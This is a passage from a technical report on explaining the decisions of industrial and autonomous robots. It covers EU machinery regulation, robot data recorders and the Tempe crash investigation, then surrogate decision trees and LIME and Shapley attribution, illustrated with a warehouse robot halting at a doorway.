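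Industry groups had lobbied for the change. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by an association of technology companies, welcomed the end of double assessment and estimated, drawing on an earlier report on AI standards, that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. The German machinery makers' association VDMA also wanted machinery moved, but warned during the negotiations that a halfway solution could create even more confusion. Its deputy director, Hartmut Rauen, argued in Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the adoption of industrial AI. His focus on the burden of regulation does not fit well with the claim that firms hesitate because they cannot understand their robots.

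Trade unions objected to the result. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called it a "major regulatory gap" because the AI Act's strictest safeguards will no longer apply to machinery automatically. In August, officers of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) illustrated the concern in Social Europe with an imagined case. A forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The officers add that technical standards can show manufacturers how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace one that is missing.

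The gap is smaller than this suggests in one respect. Machinery has not fallen behind other regulated products, because the same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for them to 2 August 2028. From January, a forklift like the one in the example would also have to record data on its braking decisions if its software counts as self-evolving. The ETUC itself noted in CEN-CENELEC's *'Don't Stop Me Now'* that the Machinery Regulation requires independent assessment of machinery that uses AI in safety functions.

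The unions' case is stronger on access and timing. A driver or safety representative would still have no right under section 1.2.1 to see the recorded data. If the Commission is late or omits a requirement, the AI Act no longer supplies it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary from a French body that follows occupational risks, also concludes that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

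Even complete delegated acts would do little to secure an explanation for the halted robot. Under the 2026 amendment, a system has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amendment's preamble excludes AI meant solely for automation, convenience or efficiency. A planner that chooses a route through the warehouse would normally fall outside this definition, so a firm that wants explanations of everyday halts will have to ask for them in the contract.

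### What an investigator needs that an operator does not

The operator at the doorway needs a short answer within seconds, just good enough to decide whom to send. An investigator can wait weeks and read raw data, but has to rule out rival causes and convince people who would prefer a different finding. That requires records from before the event, all timed by a common clock, along with the software version and settings, the commands people gave, and some assurance that nobody has altered the files.

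Commercial aircraft carry flight recorders to help investigators find the causes of accidents. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state. They argued that without it, investigators could not discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and nobody could establish responsibility. "Black box" here means a recorder that people can open, not an opaque system.

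Winfield and colleagues brought the idea into IEEE 7001, where each higher level on the scale for investigators in effect calls for a better recorder. The draft described the recorder's functions only in general terms. Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that recording can conflict with privacy and security. A warehouse recorder with a camera films the staff all day, and detailed logs could help an attacker or a competitor. Their imagined hospital cleaning robot avoids the privacy problem by recording no personal data, but an investigator may need to know where a person stood and what that person did.

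### The Tempe inquiry

The IEEE Standards Association's article *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes driverless cars for having only simple event recorders, whose data showed what went wrong but not why. A fatal accident in Arizona shows that investigators can learn much more from detailed logs, but still have to find some information elsewhere.

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019. The car's data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which ruled out a failure to detect her in the dark.

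The software had classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. By the time it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, braking could no longer prevent the collision. It then delayed its response for a second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid sharp reactions to false alarms.

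A log at investigator level 2 would have contained the sensor readings and the absence of braking, but not the changing classifications between them. Even with the fuller log, investigators could not understand why a changed label mattered, or why the car waited a second, without knowing how Uber had designed the software. They found that the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a pedestrian crossing, an omission that no log would have recorded.

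The official cause depended on more than the software's behaviour. The Board found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. A camera inside the car had recorded where the driver was looking, which a recorder covering only the software would have missed.

### Why a log and an explanation need each other

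The doorway robot can illustrate the same difference between data and explanation. Suppose an engineer measures a gap of 90 centimetres from a laser scan in the log. The robot is 70 centimetres wide and keeps a margin of 5 centimetres on each side, so it needs 80 and should have gone through. But the installer had entered the robot's width as 84 centimetres, so the planner required 94 and refused. All these figures could be in the files, but nobody has an explanation until someone compares the width the planner required with the actual width of the gap.

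That comparison is an interpretation and can be wrong. Winfield and colleagues report that the drafters of IEEE 7001 disagreed about whether a plain log was enough or a system should also put the information in context, since a system that interprets its own behaviour may introduce bias or error. An investigator is therefore safest with both, using the explanation to help decide where to look and the raw log to check the explanation.

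Without a log, a later explanation is weak evidence. Suppose that all that survives is the message "Obstacle in the doorway". An analyst draws an obstacle on a map, reruns the planner, and finds that the robot would have driven through if the obstacle had not been there. The explainer duly identifies the obstacle as the cause. How much this result favours a real pallet over a false reading depends on the ratio:

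$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{real pallet})}{P(E \mid \text{false reading})}$$

Here $E$ is the explainer's result, and each $P$ is the probability of that result if the stated cause is true. The analyst drew the obstacle in either case, so the two probabilities are about the same, their ratio is close to 1, and the result does not help decide between the causes. A recorded scan can be more informative. If a real pallet produces steady echoes in 95% of cases and a false reading does so in 5%, finding steady echoes in the log favours the real pallet by 19 to 1.

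The reconstruction becomes less reliable over time. Staff have moved the pallet, the supplier may have updated the planner, and a few centimetres can decide whether the robot passes. A rerun then shows what the current software does in an approximate copy of the doorway. If the firm has kept the original inputs, settings and software version, an analyst can replay the decision and check that it ends in the same halt. Altering the inputs to find out what caused the halt is worthwhile only after that check succeeds.

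## Building a simpler model that imitates the robot

Replaying a recorded decision can explain one halt. A firm with records of many trips can also train a surrogate model and read general rules from it. The usual choice is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs that leads to a predicted behaviour. Building one takes five steps:

1. Engineers choose state variables, the facts that might decide what the robot does, and record them at regular intervals. For the warehouse robot, these could include the width of the gap ahead and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
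2. They label each record with the behaviour the robot showed at that moment, such as driving, replanning or waiting.
3. They train several candidate models to predict the label from the variables.
4. They compare the candidates on records kept out of training and pick one for its readability and its fidelity, the share of cases in which it reproduces the robot's behaviour.
5. They read off the reason for each prediction. In a tree, this is the path from the first question (the root) to the end point (a leaf).

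Suppose that, in the warehouse logs, the robot drove through every gap of 98 centimetres or more and refused every gap of 90 or less. Tree-building programs often place a threshold midway between neighbouring values, so the tree would split at 94. An engineer who knows that the robot needs only 80 centimetres now has a reason to check its settings, and may find the wrongly entered outline. The true limit could lie anywhere between 90 and 98, however, because the logs contain no gaps between those widths.

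The path can also distinguish between robots that make the same movement for different reasons. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a simulated rescue robot that moves east. The robot is probably exploring if the questions on its path concern only unexplored rooms, but if they concern rubble, it is probably going to clear some. Zhang and colleagues caution that a tree does not explicitly model causes, so the path only suggests an intention.

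The first two steps depend most on human judgement. Labelling is easy if the software publishes the name of its current behaviour. Otherwise someone has to infer the behaviour from the robot's movements, which is harder because a robot standing still may be waiting, replanning or stuck. Robots that act on camera images also need an extra step, because people couldn't understand a tree of questions about single pixels. *ConceptTree* (2026) adds such a step for robots that handle objects. It turns the robot's observations into meaningful concepts, then builds the tree from those.

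### Trading fidelity against complexity

A formula can state what the engineers want from the surrogate $g$:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i)\neq b_i\}+\lambda\,\Omega(g)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ holds the state variables in record $i$, $b_i$ is the behaviour the robot showed and $g(x_i)$ is the surrogate's prediction. The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the sum divided by $n$ is the share of wrong predictions, or one minus the fidelity. $\Omega(g)$ measures complexity, for example by counting leaves, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it raises fidelity by more than 0.1 percentage points.

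In practice, engineers often cap the depth of the tree or the number of leaves. They can also grow a large tree and cut branches off it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) measures performance after each cut, which shows how each simplification affects it. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on who will read the tree. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses stand-in measures of "simulatability", or how easily a person could work through the model by hand.

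The formula weights all errors equally. Predicting "waiting" when the robot is replanning does little harm, but predicting "driving" when it is about to halt could mislead someone standing nearby. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) describes a method called VIPER that weights each error by how much worse the robot would do if it followed the surrogate. The weights come from estimates of each action's value, which engineers usually obtain while training the original network. A supplier that hides its software would have to release these estimates.

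### The marine study of 2023

Gavriilidis and colleagues applied the five steps to the software that SeeByte develops for marine vehicles. They began by interviewing an expert from the company and drawing a tree by hand to show how the software chooses behaviours. This showed them what to record. Their method does not use the code, but they relied on the expert's knowledge of the software to choose the variables. A warehouse firm whose supplier will not explain its software would have to guess which variables to record.

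A listening program then followed eight of the software's message channels during ten simulated missions, in which one boat worked through a plan while another looked for obstacles. The missions lasted 22.5 minutes on average and produced 5,056 records, about one every 2.7 seconds. Each record contained five variables: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective had changed, and whether there was an obstacle. Each record's label was one of six behaviours: waiting, transit, surveying, holding position, replanned transit or avoiding an obstacle.

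Gavriilidis and colleagues compared five candidate models. The table adds the number of wrong labels each model would give in an average mission of about 500 records, calculated from its fidelity.

| Model | Fidelity | Share of each behaviour recognised, averaged over behaviours | Wrong labels per mission | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.899 | 0.850 | 51 | 147.9 s |
| Decision tree | 0.898 | 0.850 | 52 | 25.1 s |
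| Support vector machine | 0.885 | 0.838 | 58 | 14.9 s |
| Naive Bayes | 0.825 | 0.862 | 89 | 0.1 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.666 | 0.829 | 169 | 4.9 s |

The decision tree, with at most eight levels and 15 leaves, was chosen because people can read it and it nearly matched the neural network. The difference between the two is about three records in 5,056.

A fidelity of 0.898 means about 50 wrong labels per mission, or one every 26 seconds on average, though the errors are unlikely to be evenly spaced. Some occurred where the variables did not clearly mark the change from one behaviour to the next, and an operator is most likely to ask for an explanation just after a change. The error rate on the questions people ask could therefore be well above 10%.

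Overall fidelity can be a poor guide. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on probabilities, made far more errors than the tree, but its average recognition rate across behaviours was slightly higher because that average counts rare behaviours as much as common ones. A firm that mainly wants explanations of rare events, such as avoiding an obstacle, should compare the candidates on those events.

### The trial on the Charles River

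Gavriilidis and colleagues then tested the tree on 1,331 records from a real mission with two boats on the Charles River in Boston, and its fidelity was 99%. For practical reasons, the boats never had to hold position during the trial, a behaviour that the tree had confused in simulation with transit, surveying and avoiding an obstacle. The result therefore does not show that the tree generalised better to real boats than to simulated ones.

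Overall fidelity depends on the mix of behaviours:

$$F=\sum_b q_b f_b$$

Here $q_b$ is the share of records that show behaviour $b$, and $f_b$ is the fidelity on those records. Suppose 80% of the simulated records were easy and the tree got 99% of them right, while the other 20% were hard and it got 53% of them right. Its overall fidelity would be $0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.53 = 0.898$. On a trial with only easy records, the same tree would reach 99% without having improved. A fair comparison would compare fidelity separately for each behaviour.

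The trial was also smaller than it appears from its 1,331 records. Records taken a few seconds apart are often nearly identical, and at the rate used in simulation, these would cover about an hour. Still, a tree trained only in simulation imitated real boats in the behaviours that did occur, which is encouraging for firms that need explanations before they can collect months of real logs.

### A false explanation and the missing variable

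Gavriilidis and colleagues illustrate four moments from one mission, and the explanation for one of them is false. The boat had already started its survey, but the progress variable led the tree to predict the wrong behaviour. The few errors in the river trial were all confusions between surveying and transit, and the researchers again suspected that the progress variable did not fully mark the change. They think the software probably uses an internal state that none of the five variables captured.

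Such a gap puts a limit on every surrogate. Suppose 100 records have the same values for all five variables, and the boat was surveying in 60 of them and in transit in 40. A model that sees only these variables has to give all 100 the same label, so it gets at least 40 wrong. Adding up the most common behaviour for each combination of values $v$ gives the highest fidelity that any surrogate could reach on those records:

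$$F_{\max}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\max_b\, n_{v,b}$$

Here $n_{v,b}$ is the number of records with combination $v$ and behaviour $b$. With five variables that each take only a few values, an engineer can calculate this in a spreadsheet before training anything.

The tree and the neural network performed almost equally well, which suggests but does not prove that both were close to this limit. Gavriilidis and colleagues expect that more training data could improve the results. But if a missing variable caused most of the errors, more records of the same five variables would help little, and the engineers would need a sixth. This could be the internal state, if the supplier published it. Otherwise, the previous behaviour or the time since the last change might substitute for it.

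### Linear model trees for continuous control

A tree with a fixed answer in each leaf suits a choice among six behaviours but is less suitable for a motor whose force can take any value. Al-Tamari and Kadour found this in a student project with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained a neural network to balance the pole, then trained a seven-level tree to imitate the network. The tree kept the pole up in all 50 test runs, but it switched rapidly between fixed forces where the network had made fine adjustments.

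A linear model tree has a linear formula in each leaf instead. The questions divide all possible situations into regions, and each region has its own formula for the output:

$$\hat y=c+\sum_f w_f x_f$$

Here $x_f$ is the value of input $f$, $w_f$ is its weight and $c$ is a constant. The formula also yields a feature attribution score for each input:

$$I_f=\frac{w_f x_f}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|}$$

Suppose that in one region, the warehouse robot's speed in metres per second is 0.2, plus 0.5 times the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, minus 0.3 times its heading error in radians. If the obstacle is 1.2 metres away and the heading error is 0.5 radians, the two inputs contribute 0.6 and −0.15, and the speed is 0.65 metres per second. The scores, which exclude the constant, are 80% for the distance and −20% for the heading error.

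*Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) uses a linear model tree to imitate a neural network that docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network sets the force and angle of two thrusters and the force of a third. When the tree steered the vessel in place of the network, it failed about 3% more often.

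The follow-up study, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022), changed how the tree grows. The program first looked for useful questions about the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, then about the nearest obstacle, and then about the vessel's speed. The table gives the average difference between tree and network, as a share of each control's range. The first row comes from a separate test, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

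| Tree | Leaves | Average error across the five controls |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 681 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Follow-up, questions in any order | 467 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Follow-up, questions in a set order | 312 | 1.3–2.2% |
| Follow-up, questions in a set order | 100 | 1.8–2.7% |

The tree with 100 leaves was more accurate than the one with 467. Knowledge of the task can therefore make a surrogate both smaller and more accurate, whereas adjusting $\lambda$ only improves one by worsening the other. Some errors were much larger than the average. For one of the main thrusters, the 312-leaf tree was off by 3.6 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation of 7.8.

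The most accurate tree has 312 leaves, with five formulas per leaf and eight weights per formula, which makes over 12,000 weights. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that all their trees are too big to understand as a whole, although a person can still examine a single leaf. The scores can also change abruptly when the vessel crosses from one region to another.

A more serious problem for the warehouse is that the scores leave out the path, the series of questions that leads to the leaf. A halted robot has a constant speed of zero. If the leaf for narrow gaps contains only that constant, every weight is zero and there are no scores. The robot halted because the gap was narrower than 94 centimetres, and that condition is in the path. An explainer for halts therefore has to report the path as well as the formula.

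Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) divide the situations differently in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*. Each region has a central point and one set of linear formulas, and every situation belongs to the region with the nearest central point. Their program adds regions only where the existing formulas do badly, since a robot may follow simple rules in open space and complicated ones near a doorway. They call the method model-agnostic, but logs alone would not be enough to apply it, because it finds the weak regions using the original system's critic, a network that estimates how good each action is.

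Physical robots have also used trees with linear leaves. In *SAGE* (2026), these trees controlled two humanoid robots that helped a person carry tables through narrow passages, and a separate safety filter could change the trees' commands. Engineers who build a surrogate for a robot with such a filter should record the commands after the filter, or the surrogate will imitate movements that the robot never made.

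### A tree for a learned drone policy

The marine software followed rules that people had written. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) instead builds trees from a policy that neural networks had learned. In the simulation, five drones exchange messages and search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell. Farooq and Iqbal trained one tree per drone on 100,000 situation-action pairs and tested it on another 20,000, with an average fidelity of 97.9%.

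This required about 1,800 leaves per tree, compared with at most 15 in the marine study. Limiting the trees to ten levels instead of 15 reduced fidelity to 91.2%, while allowing 20 levels added about 2,400 leaves but raised fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points. Farooq and Iqbal wanted the full trees mainly so that a computer could check them for safety. For human auditors, they suggest extracting the parts that lead to likely collisions. Each of these parts has 8 to 15 questions.

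The choice of variables mattered more than the depth of the tree. Trees that used only the drones' 14 raw observations reached 78.2%. Adding spatial variables, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised this to 89.4%. Information about the drones' messages raised it to 94.7%, and variables about the state of the task raised it to 97.9%. A few variables came from inside the network and described how much weight a drone gave to each message. They appeared in less than 3% of the trees' questions, so a version without access to the network would probably lose little.

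A tree that agrees with the network 97.9% of the time still disagrees with it about four times per drone in a 200-step episode. About two thirds of the disagreements occurred where at least three other drones were within communication range. A surrogate with this level of agreement can be close enough for one question and misleading for another. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3% with the model built from the trees and 0.2% with the network, while the estimated chance of capturing all three targets was 43.8% with the trees and 48.2% with the network.

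A surrogate that imitates a robot accurately in normal operation may still not be useful for diagnosing faults. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) compares two surrogates of a simulated robot that were about equally accurate when its sensors worked. The one whose structure let engineers trace each sensor's contribution was much better at diagnosing sensor faults than the other, which combined many decision trees. A firm that suspects its robots are detecting pallets that do not exist should therefore also test candidate surrogates on faulty sensor data.

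Logs contain few faults and near-failures, so engineers may have to create some. Al-Tamari and Kadour added random disturbances to their network's actions and recorded how it recovered. In a warehouse simulator, engineers could start the robot at awkward angles to the door. Zhang and colleagues used a procedure called DAgger, which collects situations that the tree's actions would lead to and trains the tree on what the original policy does in them. To use DAgger, engineers must be able to query the policy.

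### Keeping the surrogate up to date

Gavriilidis and colleagues wanted surrogates that are easy to update because suppliers keep adding behaviours for new customers. Suppose the supplier of the warehouse robot adds a behaviour called "giving way", in which the robot backs up to let a forklift pass. The old surrogate has no label for this behaviour, so every explanation of it will be wrong. If giving way makes up 5% of the records and nothing else changes, fidelity falls from 0.898 to $0.95 \times 0.898$, or about 0.853.

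To retrain the surrogate, the firm needs several things:

- the name under which the software reports the new behaviour, or a way to recognise it from the robot's movements;
- the variable that triggers it, such as a forklift nearby, which the firm may not have recorded before;
- new trips that include the behaviour, and similar situations in which the robot did not give way;
- new records of the old behaviours, since the robot may now give way where it used to wait;
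- the software version for every record, so that nobody trains the surrogate on a mixture of old and new rules.

The computing takes little time. Training the marine tree took 25 seconds, whereas the ten missions came to almost four hours of simulated time. If the new behaviour takes up only 1% of a robot's time, ten such missions would produce about 50 examples, so the engineers would have to stage more. Finding what triggers the behaviour could require another interview with the supplier's expert.

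Suppliers may also change the software without telling anyone. If the robot reports its current behaviour, a program can compare each report with the surrogate's prediction and count the disagreements. It should keep a separate count for each behaviour, because the surrogate can fail completely on a rare behaviour with little effect on overall fidelity. If the robot does not report its behaviour, staff have to label a sample of records by hand from time to time.

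Disagreements can rise even when the software has not changed. In the first docking study, Gjærum and colleagues found the biggest differences between the tree and the network in runs where the network failed, and suggested using such differences to alert a human overseer. The robot may also have met situations missing from the training data. To check, an engineer with query access can feed old recorded inputs to the current software. If a deterministic planner now gives different outputs, its code or settings have changed. If the outputs are the same, the cause is more likely in the robot's surroundings.

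Some changes go unnoticed for months. Suppose an update increases the margin on each side of the robot from 5 to 10 centimetres. With the wrongly entered width of 84 centimetres, the robot now needs a gap of 104. The surrogate still puts the limit at 94, and the error won't show until the robot meets a gap between 94 and 104 centimetres. Running the robot through a fixed set of simulated doorways after every update would reveal the change sooner.

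The claim that surrogates are easy to update remains largely untested. Gavriilidis and colleagues announce results for added behaviours at the start of their paper but do not report any. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* fitted a separate surrogate to each robot and left transfer between robots to future work. If a warehouse also needed separate surrogates for robots from three makers, each of which updates its software every quarter, the firm could face 12 rounds of checking and retraining a year. A proper test would add a behaviour to a robot that already has a working surrogate, then measure the new records and hours of expert time needed to restore fidelity on every behaviour.

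## Finding which inputs caused a single decision

Feature attribution scores the inputs to a single decision, usually by querying the software with altered copies of them. This helps an operator who has to deal with one halt at the warehouse door. A surrogate trained on months of logs describes how the robot usually behaves, so its rules may not hold for that halt.

### How LIME works

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", also builds a surrogate, but a very small one that only has to be accurate near one case. It takes five steps:

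1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the obstacles on a costmap.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, switching off a different random selection of parts in each. On a costmap, this means replacing obstacles with free space.
3. Run the robot's software on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
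5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the parts present. The coefficient of each part is its score.

The last two steps amount to choosing the scores $w_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{k}\pi_k\Big(f(z_k)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2,\qquad \pi_k=e^{-D_k^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $z_{k,i}$ is 1 if part $i$ is present in copy $k$ and 0 if it is switched off, $f(z_k)$ is the software's output for that copy, and $w_0$ is a constant. $D_k$ is the distance between copy $k$ and the original. With the usual measure of distance, $D_k^2$ is the number of parts switched off. The analyst chooses $\sigma$, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

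The running time depends mainly on the number of copies and how long the software takes to process each one. In tests by Ribeiro and colleagues, explaining one decision with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a program made of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes. Using fewer copies saves time, but LIME picks them at random, so two runs on the same input can then give noticeably different scores. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists this instability among five known problems with the method.

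The first step also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so removing patches cannot show that it caused the label. The same problem would arise if low sun dazzled a robot's camera.

The fifth step assumes that the effects of the parts add up, at least near the original input, which can be a poor assumption for robots. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) applied LIME to a learned controller that steers a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, past three obstacles. Five inputs described each situation, including the distance and angle to the nearest obstacle, and the output was the difference between the two wheel speeds. On four obstacle layouts, LIME's formulas accounted for 24–29% of the variation in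 that output, while a surrogate made of overlapping if-then rules, each with its own linear formula, accounted for 74–80%. One likely reason is that the distance to an obstacle matters much more when the obstacle is straight ahead, and a single linear formula can't represent that.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value copes with effects that do not add up by averaging over them. Suppose that the objects around the robot arrive in an empty scene one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order of arrival, so the Shapley value of object $i$ is its average credit over all possible orders:

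$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

$F$ is the set of all objects, $S$ is any group of them without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the objects in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the objects in $S$ come before $i$.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A chair, a bin and a wall stand near the warehouse robot's path, and the output is how far the path deviates from the route, in metres. An engineer runs the planner on every combination of objects:

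| Objects present | Deviation (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Chair | 0.6 |
| Bin | 0.2 |
| Wall | 0 |
| Chair and bin | 1.2 |
| Chair and wall | 0.8 |
| Bin and wall | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.4 |

Three objects can arrive in six orders. In one, the bin comes first and adds 0.2 metres, then the chair adds 1.0 and the wall adds the last 0.2.

| Order of arrival | Chair | Bin | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
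| Chair, bin, wall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chair, wall, bin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bin, chair, wall | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bin, wall, chair | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wall, chair, bin | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wall, bin, chair | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.9** | **0.4** | **0.1** |

The three values add up to the full deviation of 1.4 metres. Removing one object at a time from the full scene is quicker, but it gives 1.2 for the chair, 0.6 for the bin and 0.2 for the wall, or 2.0 in total. The total is too high because the chair pushes the path further when the bin or the wall is also there, and this method counts each of those joint effects twice.

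The larger figures are still right for some purposes. If a worker moves only the chair, the deviation falls by 1.2 metres, whatever the chair's Shapley value. Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026) similarly object in *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* that attribution can identify important objects without identifying the change that would let the robot proceed. Their method alters one object at a time and replans. But changing one object at a time can also mislead. If a chair and a pallet each block the door completely, moving either one alone still leaves the door blocked, so both score zero. Shapley values would give each half the credit for the halt.

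LIME's scores for the same scene depend on $\sigma$. If the engineer fits the formula to all eight combinations with equal weights, the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which match the Shapley values only because the numbers here are simple. If $\sigma$ is 1, the scores become 1.04, 0.49 and 0.15, and as $\sigma$ shrinks further they approach 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. An explanation should always state $\sigma$, because the scores change with it even though the planner's behaviour does not.

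Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a mathematical reason to prefer Shapley values. They consider methods that, like LIME, give each input a score and explain an output as the sum of those scores. Among these methods, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output being explained, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if the system changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. This result does not settle whether people need explanations of this kind. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the values fall short of what people expect from an explanation, and advises against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear meaning.

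Computing exact Shapley values requires running the planner on every combination of present and absent objects, which means $2^n$ runs for $n$ objects. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, ten objects take about ten seconds (1,024 runs) and twenty take almost three hours (over a million runs). In practice, analysts estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does this with a weighted linear fit like LIME's, but derives the weights from the Shapley formula instead of leaving them to the analyst.

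### Explaining a robot's local planner

Halilović and Krivić used LIME in the laboratory doorway experiment described earlier, in which they erased obstacles from a TIAGo robot's costmap and reran its local planner. They divided the obstacles into segments with SLIC, a standard image-processing program, and kept the route, the robot's outline and its current speed the same in every rerun. The output was the sum of the distances from each point of the new path to the nearest point of the route.

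They presented the result as a coloured map. Green segments increased the deviation, red ones reduced it, and a stronger colour means a larger effect. The three cases came out as follows:

- **Clear doorway:** The robot had started too close to the right-hand wall and had to correct its position. The right-hand wall was green and the left-hand wall red, since the two together squeezed the path towards the opening.
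- **Doorway blocked by a chair:** The chair was green. The wall was red because without it the planner could have found a way round, and that path would have strayed from the route.
- **One of two openings blocked by a bin:** Both nearby obstacles were green, but only removing the bin would have returned the robot to its route.

The red wall in the second case could mislead an operator because it appears to have helped the robot keep to its route, when it was part of the reason the robot was stuck. The scores explain deviation from the route, and a robot that cannot move may deviate very little. For a halt, a better output to explain would be whether the planner finds any path to the other side of the door.

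LIME attributes every difference between two paths to the obstacles, which is why Halilović and Krivić excluded planners that sample paths at random. Suppose such a planner's deviation varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. To measure the difference between two scenes with a standard error of 0.05 metres, an engineer would need to run the planner $2 \times (0.3/0.05)^2 = 72$ times on each. The eight scenes in the invented example would then take 576 runs instead of eight. If the supplier lets the engineer fix the planner's random numbers, one run per scene is enough, but the explanation then holds only for that set of numbers.

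Speed was a problem even with a deterministic planner. TIAGo's planner produced a new path every 200 milliseconds, and each explanation required rerunning that planner many times. Dividing up the map took a fixed amount of time, but the total time grew in proportion to the number of copies LIME made, and the reruns accounted for most of it. Even with few copies, which made the explanations worse, LIME could not keep up with the planner.

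### A network trained on LIME's explanations

To get faster explanations, Halilović and Krivić ran LIME in advance and trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the results. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, which forces the first to improve. In this case, the first network received a picture of the costmap, the route and the local path, and learned to produce the coloured map that LIME would have made. They used 240 pairs of pictures for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing.

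The trained network takes an average of 0.25 seconds per explanation, regardless of the number of obstacles. At four explanations a second, it still can't cover all five paths the planner produces in that time, but it is fast enough for an engineer to watch the explanation change on a screen as the robot drives. The extra speed is less useful to an operator whose robot has already stopped, for example at a door, because there is time to run LIME.

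The main drawback is that the network never queries the planner. LIME scores a chair by running the planner without it, whereas the network colours the chair based on its resemblance to earlier pictures. If the supplier updates the planner, LIME's next explanation reflects the change, but the network keeps colouring maps according to the old planner. The picture also omits the robot's outline and the limits on its movement, so Halilović and Krivić expect that each type of robot may need its own trained network.

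They judged the network's accuracy by eye. In the three doorway cases, the network's colours were blurred and some less important wall segments were coloured differently than in LIME's output, but the main obstacles remained clear. They did not systematically test the network in very complex surroundings. A simple numerical check would be to count how many of the 60 test maps have the same most important obstacle in both the network's and LIME's outputs.

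The same kind of shortcut exists for Shapley values. *FastSHAP* (2021) describes a network that estimates them in a single pass, orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each input. Its training uses a formula that the correct values satisfy, so it doesn't require computing them first. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains networks on noisy estimates that take little compute. Random errors in these estimates can cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors do not. If LIME always divides the map badly, a network trained on its results will learn the same fault.

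### What happens when an input is switched off

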